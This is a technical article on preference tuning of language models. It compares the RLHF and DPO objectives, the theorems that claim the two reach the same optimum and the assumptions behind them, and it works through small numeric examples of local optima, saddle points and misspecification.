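# Global and local optima in preference tuning of language models

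## What preference tuning optimises

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model, in which developers adjust the model to favour the responses people prefer. By then the model has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text. It has usually also gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good example answers. Preference tuning uses data that takes less work to produce, because a person only reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, rather than writing an ideal answer.

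There are two standard ways to use such choices. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model, a network that scores each response, and then trains the language model by reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains the language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model. Several theorems state that the two methods have the same best solution under certain conditions. Gradient training may not reach that solution, and judging how far it falls short requires knowing exactly what each method optimises.

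### From comparisons to a reward

Researchers treat the language model as a policy π, a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference tuning, normally the supervised fine-tuned one. A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, where w and l stand for winner and loser.

People disagree about such pairs. The best-known early use of RLHF on a general assistant is InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, which OpenAI presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Its labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, on 33,000 prompts, and any two of them agreed on about 73% of comparisons. A model of preferences therefore has to predict probabilities and not verdicts. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes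 that every response has a reward r(x, y) and that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function.

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. A response whose reward is one unit higher has a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of two units gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same number to every reward for a prompt changes no prediction. In their tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain the sigmoid as a model of how people choose. A person perceives each response's reward with some random error and picks whichever looks higher. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, this produces exactly the same formula. In RLHF, developers train the reward model, a neural network, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under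 the formula.

The assumption forces preferences into a single ranking, but a group of people may not have one. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, three people each rank three answers consistently, yet two thirds of them prefer the first answer to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. No assignment of rewards to the answers can match all three majority preferences.

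### The KL-regularised objective

With a reward in hand, one might simply look for the policy with the highest average reward. That would be a mistake. The reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it has seen, and a policy that chases its score without restraint tends to drift away from such text and to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. RLHF therefore maximises a penalised quantity, the KL-regularised objective:

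J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward of responses drawn from the policy. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over these responses. The divergence is zero when the policy matches the reference and grows as the policy moves away from it. The positive number β controls how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

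Over the set of all possible policies this problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

Each response's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes the result as the reference policy reweighted by reward.

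Take one prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, and let β be 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 |

The products sum to Z = 2.793, and dividing each product by Z gives the last column. C has the highest reward but gets only a little more than half the probability because of the divergence penalty. A policy that always answered C would have a reward of 2 and a divergence penalty of log 5, about 1.61, for a total of 0.39. The unchanged reference policy scores 0.70, and the optimum scores 1.03.

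Rearranging the objective shows that π_opt is its unique maximiser. For any policy π and a given prompt x, J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_opt. A policy's shortfall on this objective is therefore β times its divergence from π_opt. For the reference policy, the shortfall is 1.03 − 0.70 = 0.33.

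The optimum depends strongly on β. At β = 10 the optimum in the example is about (0.465, 0.308, 0.227), close to the reference. The reinforcement learning experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used β = 0.05, and 0.0325 with the largest reward models, which are harder to exploit. With the toy rewards above, β = 0.05 would give C all but about three billionths of the probability. The comparison is loose, since β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, and reward models differ widely in their output range. Still, the optimum at a small β can lie very far from where training starts.

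Computing π_opt directly is infeasible for a real model because Z(x) sums over every possible response. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^510 different responses of a hundred tokens. RLHF instead approaches the optimum by trial and error, using a policy-gradient method, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty. The algorithm then shifts the weights so that responses with better scores than expected become more probable and the others less so. Another network, the value model, predicts the expected score at each token. To discourage large updates, PPO gives no further credit for moving a token's probability in the favoured direction once it is a set fraction away from its value at sampling time. The cycle then repeats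 with fresh responses from the updated policy, which makes this online training.

### The DPO loss

DPO works from a fixed set of preference pairs, which makes it offline training. It needs a score for each response and takes one from the policy itself. The implicit reward of a response is β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), which is positive if tuning has made the response more probable than it was and negative if less. The margin of a preference pair is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Written out, the loss that DPO minimises is

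L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ],

where the average runs over the pairs in the dataset and the expression inside σ is the margin. The formula is the Bradley-Terry likelihood with implicit rewards in the place of a reward model's scores.

The loss falls when the policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference policy. At the start of training the two policies are identical, so every margin is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. A pair's loss is 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 2.13 at a margin of −2. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

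The DPO loss depends only on responses in the dataset, and it doesn't fix their absolute probabilities. As Lambert points out, the loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less probable, provided the rejected one drops faster. DPO is still much simpler to run than PPO because it requires no sampling during training. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

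### Valleys, passes and plains

A loss is like a landscape in which each position is a possible solution and the height is that solution's loss. (Flipping the sign of the KL-regularised objective makes it a loss too.) At each step, gradient training computes the slope at its current position and moves a short way downhill.

A global optimum is a point with the lowest loss in the whole set under consideration. That set must be specified, because the lowest loss among all policies may be lower than the lowest loss among the policies a particular network can represent. At a local optimum, no small change lowers the loss. If a lower loss exists elsewhere, the local optimum is spurious, and an optimiser that only takes small steps that reduce the loss will stay there. At a saddle point, the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Optima and saddle points are both stationary points,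 where the gradient is zero. A plateau is a wide region where the loss is almost flat, with lower loss beyond it. The gradient there is so small that progress nearly stops, even though the optimiser has not reached an optimum.

A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its surface never passes below the surface. A convex loss has no spurious local optima, and any point where its gradient is zero is a global optimum. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, traces this to the fact that the tangent at any point never rises above the surface, so local measurements give information about the whole surface. Neural network losses generally lack this property, so nothing about the global optimum follows from a small gradient. Even a convex loss, however, need not have a lowest point. The loss on a single preference pair, for example,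 is a convex function of its margin, but it keeps falling toward zero as the margin grows and never reaches it.

### Policies and weights

Expected reward is linear in the policy's response probabilities and the KL penalty is convex, so the negated KL-regularised objective is convex in those probabilities and has a single minimum. But training algorithms directly adjust the network's weights, often billions of them, and the probabilities depend on the weights through many layers of non-linear computation. An objective that is convex in a network's outputs need not be convex in its weights. Zhao illustrates this with squared error, which is convex in a network's predictions but usually non-convex in its weights.

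A network's parametrisation can introduce a saddle point that is absent from the policy landscape, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose a prompt has two responses, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards 0 and 1, and let β be 1. The optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 0.731. Now let the log-odds of the better response equal a·b, where a and b are the two weights. At a = b = 0 the network reproduces the reference policy, with an objective of 0.50 compared with 0.62 at the optimum. Changing either weight alone leaves the product at zero, so the gradient is zero and gradient training that starts exactly there stays there. This point is a saddle because raising both weights together improves the objective, while moving them in opposite directions worsens it. The parametrisation also allows several weight settings to produce the same optimal policy,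 including a = b = 1, a = b = −1, and a = 2 with b = ½.

An optimum over policies is different from an optimum over weights, and the closed-form solution above is an optimum over policies. Zeng and colleagues state that it holds when one optimises over the whole policy space. Yet their summaries of RLHF and DPO follow the field's custom of giving each method's output as the exact minimiser over the network's parameters. In the tutorial's discussion of supervised fine-tuning, they say that exact minimisation is not possible for non-convex policy classes and that they know of no studies of how the resulting errors affect performance. "Not possible" is probably too strong, because non-convexity removes the guarantee of success without proving that training fails.

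### Five causes of a shortfall

A tuned model can end up worse than the theoretical optimum for at least five reasons, most of which can be told apart using responses A, B and C.

- Training may settle in a spurious local optimum. The network could represent a better policy, but no small change of its weights leads towards one.
- It may be crossing a plateau when the training budget runs out. A way down exists, and the gradient is too weak to follow it in the steps available.
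- The loss may lack a unique minimiser. Suppose labellers compare only A and C, any number of times, and choose C in 88% of cases. The DPO loss then fixes the ratio between the probabilities of A and C and leaves B free. A policy of about (0.025, 0.900, 0.075) has the same loss as the optimal (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), although it nearly always answers B. If every labeller chose C, the loss would have no minimiser at all.
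- The model class may not contain the right answer, which is misspecification. A network that could only give B and C equal probabilities would miss the optimum however well it trained. A reward model faces the same problem when people's preferences run in a circle.
- The data may be too few or too narrow. If labellers happen to choose C in eight comparisons out of ten, the estimated reward gap is 1.4 and not 2, and perfect training then finds the optimum for the wrong reward. Coverage, the extent to which the dataset includes the responses that the tuned policy may produce, belongs here as well. Poor coverage is also a common reason why a loss has many minimisers, so the two causes often occur together.

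Only the local optimum and the plateau are optimisation error in the strict sense, a shortfall that remains because training stopped or got stuck before reaching the best solution the model can represent. All five problems can look the same from outside, because each can leave a model scoring lower than the theory predicts, but they need very different remedies. Longer training may move a model off a plateau, but it cannot supply a missing comparison between B and C. If the estimated reward is wrong, optimising it more closely can make the responses worse.

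## What the equivalence results claim and assume

The claim that RLHF and DPO produce the same model comes from the derivation of DPO. Rafailov and colleagues started from the KL-regularised objective and rearranged it to eliminate the reward model. The first three of the derivation's four steps are exact algebra about an optimal policy, and the fourth replaces that policy with a trainable network.

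### From the optimal policy to the trained one

The first step is the closed-form solution from the previous section, which holds for any reward r:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

The second step inverts this formula. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through its own optimal policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is still infeasible to compute, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The third step substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. The term β log Z(x) occurs in both rewards and cancels:

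P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log( π_r(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π_r(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) ).

The example with responses A, B and C, with β = 1, confirms the cancellation.

| Response | Reward | Optimal ÷ reference probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.358 | −1.027 |
| B | 1 | 0.973 | −0.027 |
| C | 2 | 2.645 | 0.973 |

Every log-ratio is 1.027 below its reward, because log Z = log 2.793 = 1.027. The differences are unchanged, so B is still 1 above A and C is still 2 above A, and the log-ratios predict the same choices as the rewards.

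The fourth step replaces π_r with π_θ, the policy of a network with weights θ, and adjusts θ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the DPO loss. Until this step, the policy in the formula was optimal by definition, but now it is whatever policy the network currently represents. It matches the optimum only if the data determine that optimum, the network can represent it, and training finds it.

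Rafailov and colleagues point out that the trained policy π_θ is always optimal in one sense, because it is the optimal policy for DPO's implicit reward. This is true even at the start of training, when the implicit reward of every response is zero and the optimal policy is the untouched reference. So being optimal for its own implicit reward doesn't show that a policy is good. The implicit reward must also be the one that best explains the data, and the derivation guarantees this only at the minimum of the loss. Lambert writes that DPO takes gradient steps directly towards the optimal solution of the RLHF objective. More exactly, it takes steps that reduce a classification loss whose minimiser, under the right conditions, is that solution.

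Rafailov and colleagues also prove that considering only implicit rewards loses no generality, provided the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. If rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt are grouped together, each group contains exactly one reward that is the implicit reward of some policy. For the group containing the rewards (0, 1, 2), it is (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973). The theorem covers all policies, but a particular network can represent only some of them. The argument does not require the Bradley-Terry model. The same steps work for rankings of several responses, and *DPO Unchained* (2026) extends the connection to other models of human choice and to non-convex losses.

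### When rewards and policies come from matching classes

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved versions of the equivalence for restricted classes of networks and finite datasets. They wanted to explain what RLHF gains from first training a reward model. This is unclear because a reward model cannot hold more information about people's preferences than the data it was trained on, and sampling responses from the policy adds none.

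Let Π be the set of policies that the language model can represent, and R the set of reward functions that the reward model can represent. Each policy defines a reward function, the log-probability it gives to a whole response, and R(Π) is the set of these functions. The theorems assume that R = R(Π). This is plausible, since developers usually build a reward model from the same network as the policy, with a new final layer that outputs one score. The assumption is false if taken literally, because a policy's probabilities must sum to one, while a reward model can add any constant to its scores. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the two sets only up to such constants, and it is sensible to read the assumption that way here too.

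According to Theorem 2.2, two methods return the same policy. The first fits a policy to the preference pairs by maximum likelihood, with log-probabilities as the rewards. The second fits a reward model to the same pairs, then finds the policy in Π with the highest expected reward plus entropy. The entropy bonus favours policies that spread their probability over many responses. The theorem sets β to 1 and uses this bonus in place of the KL penalty, so it leaves out the reference policy.

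Both methods begin by maximising the same likelihood over the same set of functions, so the best reward function r̂ must be the log-probability of the best policy π̂. The reinforcement learning stage then amounts to finding the policy in Π with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution proportional to exp(r̂). Since exp(r̂) is π̂, which belongs to Π, the search returns π̂ with zero divergence. With the rewards 0, 1 and 2, that policy is (0.090, 0.245, 0.665). The argument does not depend on the amount of data or its coverage, and Π need not contain the policy that people would want, so misleading data affect both methods in the same way.

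Theorem 2.3 restores the reference policy and equates RLHF with DPO. DPO's implicit reward is the log-ratio of the policy to the reference, so its optimal policy is the maximum-likelihood policy multiplied by the reference policy and normalised. In the example, multiplying (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) by the reference probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and normalising gives (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), the familiar optimum. A network that can represent the maximum-likelihood policy may be unable to represent this optimum. The theorem therefore adds a realisability assumption that Π contains the policy that fits the data best among all policies, both with the reference policy in the loss and without it. The rest of the proof is as before. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy closest to the normalised product of exp(r̂) and the reference, which is DPO's solution.

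Both theorems assume exact optimisation, as Swamy and colleagues state. This must hold at every stage: the reward model must reach the highest likelihood in R, reinforcement learning must find the best policy in Π, and the direct fit must reach its maximum. (Shi and colleagues use "exact optimisation" for a stronger assumption that also includes unlimited preference data.) The proofs also assume that each maximiser is unique. Swamy and colleagues note that the argument otherwise applies to sets of maximisers. The methods then share only a set of solutions, and two training runs may end at different members of it.

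Assuming exact optimisation also leaves out how the parametrisation affects training. The theorems require R and R(Π) to contain the same functions, "regardless of how they are represented", because the maximum of a likelihood does not depend on the parametrisation, although the path of gradient training does. Replacing the product a·b in the earlier two-weight example with a single weight c leaves the set of policies unchanged, so the theorems do not distinguish the two networks. But when the weights start at zero, gradient training moves c towards the optimum and leaves a and b at their saddle point.

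There are signs that the premises fail in practice. In Swamy and colleagues' own experiments, online DPO outperformed offline DPO even though the reward and policy networks were closely matched. Shi and colleagues prove that, even with exact optimisation, the equality can fail when only one of the reward and policy classes contains the right answer.

### A family of objectives

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, derived RLHF and DPO as special cases of one objective. For a given prompt, it is to maximise

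E[ Ψ( P(y preferred to y′) ) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y comes from the policy π, and y′ comes from μ, the policy that generated the responses in the preference data. Ψ is any function that never decreases as the probability rises.

RLHF and DPO correspond to setting Ψ to the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log( q/(1 − q) ). If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the log-odds of preferring y to y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, so the general objective becomes the KL-regularised reward objective.

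Other choices of Ψ lead to other policies, so two methods in the same family are not necessarily equivalent. If Ψ returns the probability unchanged, the first term becomes the policy's average chance of beating a response from μ. Azar and colleagues call the resulting method IPO and favour it because log-odds grow without limit as preferences approach certainty. In the example, with μ equal to the reference policy, the average chances of A, B and C are 0.35, 0.57 and 0.76. The IPO optimum at β = 1 is (0.427, 0.317, 0.256), which is much closer to the reference than (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) is.

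RLHF and DPO share an optimum even if the Bradley-Terry model is false. Azar and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry loss of any reward r equals the DPO loss of its optimal policy π_r, whatever people prefer. The reward with the lowest loss therefore corresponds to the policy with the lowest loss, if a lowest loss exists. For the three people whose majority preferences run in a circle, the best-fitting rewards are all equal if each pair of answers occurs equally often in the data. Both methods then return the reference policy unchanged and capture none of the majority preferences.

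Azar and colleagues state the equivalence only for the "global optimisers" of the two objectives. They prove one result about local optima. Among policies that give positive probability to exactly the responses that μ can produce, the IPO loss has a single local minimum, which is also the global one. Their proof gives every response its own adjustable logit, the raw score that a softmax function turns into a probability. The loss is a convex quadratic in these logits, but it need not be convex in the weights of a network that computes them.

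### Equal optima and equal gradients

Two objectives can have the same best solution and still rank other solutions differently. Suppose labellers compare each pair from A, B and C equally often, with unlimited data. The KL-regularised objective and the DPO loss are then both optimal at (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). The policy (0.011, 0.352, 0.637), which almost eliminates A, does better than the reference policy on the KL-regularised objective (0.87 against 0.70) but worse on the DPO loss (0.76 against 0.69).

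The DPO loss and the KL-regularised objective weight errors differently. Labellers choose A over B 27% of the time, but this policy's implicit rewards predict 2%. The DPO loss weights that error by how often the pair occurs in the data. The KL-regularised objective weights each response by the policy's own probability, so a mistake about a response the policy hardly ever gives has little effect. An RLHF run that stopped at this policy would have improved on its starting point, while a DPO run would have to increase its loss to get there. A theorem about equal optima does not cover either run, because this policy is not an optimum.

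Two losses are equivalent in a stronger sense if they have the same gradient at every setting of the weights. They then have the same stationary points and plateaus, and gradient descent from the same start follows the same path on both, whether or not that path ends at a global optimum.

Swamy and colleagues' Theorem 2.4 is a result of this kind, though it concerns imitation of good answers and not RLHF. It compares supervised fine-tuning with a variant of SPIN, or self-play fine-tuning. SPIN builds preference pairs in which the preferred response is a good example answer and the rejected one is a fresh sample from the current model. The variant uses a linear link, meaning that its loss is the negative of the margin, without the sigmoid and logarithm of DPO. Its gradient therefore has two parts. One raises the log-probability of the example answer, exactly as supervised fine-tuning does.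 The other lowers the log-probability of the sampled response, and its average over samples is zero:

Σ π(y|x) · ∇ log π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇ 1 = 0.

Suppose the current policy gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the example answer is C. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the three logits in the direction (−0.5, −0.3, +0.8). A SPIN update pushes them in the direction (−1, 0, +1) if the model samples A and (0, −1, +1) if it samples B, and leaves them unchanged if it samples C. The average of these updates, weighted by the probability of each sample, is (−0.5, −0.3, +0.8), the same as for supervised fine-tuning.

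The theorem requires no assumptions about the network or the optimum, so if supervised fine-tuning is moving toward a poor local optimum, linear SPIN is too, on average. Its individual updates are noisier, and an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, may respond to that noise. The cancellation depends on the linear link, because a sigmoid would weight the samples unequally.

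Shi and colleagues prove an approximate match between RLHF and DPO. Their Theorem 2 concerns online DPO, which samples new response pairs during training, has them labelled, and applies the DPO loss to them. Each pair contributes to the DPO gradient in proportion to σ(Δr) − σ(Δr̂), where σ is the sigmoid function, Δr is the true reward gap between the two responses, and Δr̂ is the gap in implicit reward. The gradient of the KL-regularised objective contains Δr − Δr̂ instead. When the two gaps are close, the first expression is roughly the second multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid at Δr̂.

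The PILAF sampler, which Shi and colleagues take from earlier work, removes this factor by drawing pairs in inverse proportion to the slope. It chooses at random between two procedures. In one, both responses come from the current policy. In the other, one response comes from a distribution proportional to π^(1+β) · π_ref^(−β), which lies further from the reference than the current policy does, and the other from one proportional to π^(1−β) · π_ref^β, which lies closer to it. For a single prompt x the result is

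∇L_online(x) = −( 2β / Z_θ(x) ) · ∇( J(x) − (1/4β) · E[ ε · (Δr − Δr̂)² ] ).

J(x) is the KL-regularised objective with the true reward, the average runs over pairs from the current policy, and Z_θ(x) is the average of one over the slope. The theorem holds Z_θ(x) and the sampling distribution fixed when taking the gradient. The error ε varies from pair to pair and is, in effect, the relative error in that pair's contribution. If true rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and no implicit gap is wrong by more than δ, then

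|ε| ≤ δ / ( 6√3 · σ′(R_max + δ) ), where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid.

The first update in the example shows how close the match is. Training starts from the reference policy, and the table lists the push on each logit, with the KL-regularised gradient multiplied by 2β/Z_θ(x), which is ½ at this point.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularised objective | −0.175 | +0.045 | +0.130 |
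| Online DPO with the PILAF sampler | −0.145 | +0.042 | +0.104 |
| Offline DPO, each pair equally common | −0.204 | 0 | +0.204 |

Online DPO follows nearly the same direction as the KL-regularised objective. Offline DPO does not change B's logit, although all three methods have the same optimum.

The theorem guarantees a much looser match than the one in this example. At the start of training, R_max and δ are both 2, and the bound allows a relative error of about 1,100%, while the actual error for the pair A and C is 24%. Once every implicit gap is within 0.1 of the truth, the bound falls to about 10%. The theorem is therefore informative mainly near the optimum, which a model that has stopped early has not reached. Larger rewards make the error worse. With rewards of 0, 10 and 20, the first contribution from A and C would be 90% too small. Shi and colleagues warn that online DPO may converge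 slowly or even diverge when rewards are large.

They also ran a small test on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They multiplied the reward by 0.4, 1 and 4, and RLHF gained a clear advantage over online DPO as the scale grew. This result agrees with the theorem but is not decisive, because a larger reward also moves the optimum further from the starting point.

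The match holds for each prompt separately. The factor 2β/Z_θ(x) varies between prompts, and all prompts share the same weights, so the total gradient of online DPO can point in a different direction from that of the overall objective. Where the match is close for every prompt, online DPO has the same solution as the KL-regularised objective and the same difficulties. For example, a region where the objective is nearly flat for each prompt is also nearly flat for online DPO.

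| Source | Claim | Premises | Needs the global optimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy | Bradley-Terry preferences; a reference policy that gives every response positive probability; all policies allowed; data that fix every reward difference | Yes, for both methods |
| Azar and colleagues | The same, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model holds | All policies allowed; the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimiser | Yes, for both methods |
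| Swamy and colleagues, Theorem 2.2 | RLHF with an entropy bonus equals maximum likelihood | Matching reward and policy classes; no reference policy; unique maximisers, or a comparison of whole sets | Yes, at every stage |
| Swamy and colleagues, Theorem 2.3 | RLHF equals DPO | As for Theorem 2.2, but with a reference policy and realisability | Yes, at every stage |
| Swamy and colleagues, Theorem 2.4 | Linear SPIN has the same expected gradient as supervised fine-tuning | Rejected responses sampled from the current policy | No |
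| Shi and colleagues, Theorem 2 | Online DPO approximately follows the gradient of the KL-regularised objective, prompt by prompt | PILAF sampler; Bradley-Terry preferences; bounded rewards; small errors in the implicit reward gaps | No, but the guarantee is tight only when the implicit rewards are nearly right |

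## When a non-convex objective has bad local optima

The theorems that equate RLHF with DPO apply to trained models only if training reaches the global optimum. The KL-regularised objective is strictly concave as a function of the policy (its negative is convex), so it has a single peak, but it is usually non-concave as a function of the weights. Non-concavity alone does not create bad local optima. Whether they exist depends on how the weights tie the probabilities of different responses together.

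### One free score per response

The simplest parametrisation gives every response y to a prompt its own softmax score s(y), so that π(y) is proportional to exp(s(y)). Researchers call this the tabular case because a table could hold the scores. This parametrisation can represent every policy that gives all responses nonzero probability.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, point out that expected reward is non-concave in such scores, with or without an entropy bonus. It is also non-concave with a KL penalty. In the earlier example, the prompt has two responses with rewards 0 and 1, equally likely under the reference policy, and β = 1. As the log-odds of the better response rise, the objective climbs to 0.620 at log-odds of 1, then falls to 0.340 at 5 and only slightly further, to 0.307, at 10. Once a concave function starts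 to fall, it must keep falling at least as steeply, but this one levels off.

Levelling off is the only thing that goes wrong. For a single prompt, the gradient with respect to one score is

∂J/∂s(y) = π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − J ].

The first two terms in the bracket are the response's penalised reward, and J is the average of that quantity over the policy's responses. At a stationary point this expression is zero for every response. A softmax never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so the bracket itself has to vanish, and every response must have the same penalised reward. Solving for π(y) then gives the closed-form optimum. The only stationary policy is therefore the best one. (Adding the same number to all scores leaves the policy unchanged, so strictly there is a line of optimal scores.)

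The factor π(y) does cause a different problem. A response that the policy almost never gives has almost no gradient, however good it is. Progress can therefore be extremely slow, although from any policy short of the optimum there is still a direction that increases the objective.

### A trap with one weight

Now suppose the model has far fewer weights than responses. A prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, with rewards 1, 0 and 2. Readers like a quick answer, like a thorough one better, and have no use for anything in between. The model has a single weight θ, which controls length:

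π_θ(y) is proportional to exp( θ · f(y) ), with f = −1 for the short answer, 0 for the medium one and 1 for the long one.

The reference policy has θ = −3 and nearly always gives the short answer. With β = 0.1, the slope of the KL-regularised objective is

dJ/dθ = Cov(r, f) − β · (θ + 3) · Var(f),

where the covariance and variance are those under the current policy. At the reference the second term is zero and the covariance is −0.040. Gradient ascent with small steps therefore lowers θ, and it continues towards a local optimum near −13.

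| Policy | θ | Short | Medium | Long | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −3 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 0.955 |
| Local optimum | −13 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.995 |
| Lowest point between the optima | −0.50 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 0.772 |
| Global optimum of the family | 17 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.395 |
| Optimum over all policies | none | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.982 | 1.397 |

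As the policy shifts from short answers to long ones, it passes through a range where it often gives the useless medium answer. The objective falls until θ reaches about −0.50, then rises. Training ends at −13 if it starts below that point and at 17 if it starts above it.

The bad local optimum arises because a single weight ties the short and long answers' scores together. If each answer's score could change independently, the gradients at the reference policy would be +0.043 for the short answer, −0.045 for the medium one and +0.002 for the long one, so both good answers would gain on the bad one. But the single weight raises the long answer's score only by lowering the short answer's score by the same amount. The short answer is 400 times as likely as the long one, so its gradient outweighs the long answer's. The gradient for the weight is therefore −0.043 + 0.002, or about −0.040 when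 calculated from the unrounded gradients.

The family's limited capacity has little effect on its best policy, which comes within 0.002 of the best possible policy. But it also creates a barrier to training, and a run that gets stuck there loses 0.400. The calculation uses exact gradients and the true reward, so this loss isn't caused by sampling noise or a faulty reward model.

The KL penalty isn't the cause either. Without it, the dividing line shifts from −0.50 to about −1.0, and training from the reference still moves toward the short answer. But the penalty does affect whether the short-answer optimum is only local. At β = 0.2, its value of 0.990 exceeds the long-answer optimum's 0.790, so it becomes the global optimum of the family. The remaining gap to the best of all policies, at 1.053, is then due entirely to misspecification, although the model behaves almost exactly as before.

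The trap is also hard to recognise during training. With a step size of 1, gradient ascent takes about 160 steps to reach θ = −5, where the objective is already 0.990, and nearly a million steps to reach −12. A developer who sees the gradient shrink could easily mistake this for a plateau and train for longer, which would only move the model further from the long answer.

One more weight removes the trap. Let it multiply f², which is 1 for the short and long answers and 0 for the medium one, so that the model can suppress the medium answer directly. The rewards are now exactly 0.5f + 1.5f², a weighted sum of the two features. Whenever the rewards have this form, with weights w, and the reference policy belongs to the family, the gradient is

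∇J = β · G(θ) · (θ* − θ), with θ* = θ_ref + w/β.

G(θ) is the covariance matrix of the features under the current policy. Multiplying by a covariance matrix never rotates a vector by more than 90 degrees, so a small enough gradient step never moves the weights further from θ*. If no combination of the features is the same for all responses, each such step moves the weights strictly closer to θ*, and the gradient vanishes only there. In the example, θ* is (2, 15), which gives the best of all policies, (0.018, 0.000, 0.982). Free scores are the special case in which each response has its own feature. The argument also holds for many prompts if one set of weights fits the rewards for all of them.

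### The same family under DPO

For the one-weight model, the margin of a preference pair is β(θ + 3) times the difference in f between the preferred and the rejected answer. This is linear in θ, because the normalising constant of the policy cancels. The DPO loss is therefore convex in θ and cannot have a spurious local optimum, although its minimum can still be at a value of θ that gives a poor policy.

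If there are unlimited comparisons and labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards, the minimum depends on which answers they compare.

| Pairs in the data | θ at the minimum of the DPO loss | KL-regularised objective there |
|---|---|---|
| Short and medium only | −13 | 0.995 |
| Both answers sampled from the reference policy | −10.3 | 0.995 |
| All three pairs equally often | 1.26 | 1.09 |
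| Short and long only | 2 | 1.23 |
| Medium and long only | 17 | 1.395 |

A lower θ better fits comparisons of short with medium answers, and a higher θ better fits comparisons of medium with long answers. A single weight cannot fit both, so the minimum is a compromise that depends on how common each kind of pair is. When both answers come from the reference policy, 95% of the pairs with two different answers compare short with medium, so the long answer has little effect on the minimum even though labellers prefer it whenever they see it.

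With this dataset, RLHF ends near θ = −13 and DPO near −10.3. Both models give the short answer almost every time, and both score 0.995. RLHF has stopped at a spurious local optimum of its objective. DPO has reached the global minimum of its loss, but that minimum is in the wrong place because the family cannot express the true reward differences and the data emphasise the wrong pair. Restarting both methods at θ = 0, with the reference policy unchanged, distinguishes the two failures, since RLHF climbs to 17 and DPO returns to −10.3. Adding comparisons of medium and long answers moves DPO's solution but does not help RLHF if the reward model was already accurate.

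The first and last rows of the table match RLHF's two optima because each optimum here is the solution to a problem with only two answers. The KL-regularised objective weights answers by the policy's own probabilities. Near −13, the policy gives the long answer so rarely that only the reward gap between short and medium matters. Near 17, the short answer is the one too rare to matter.

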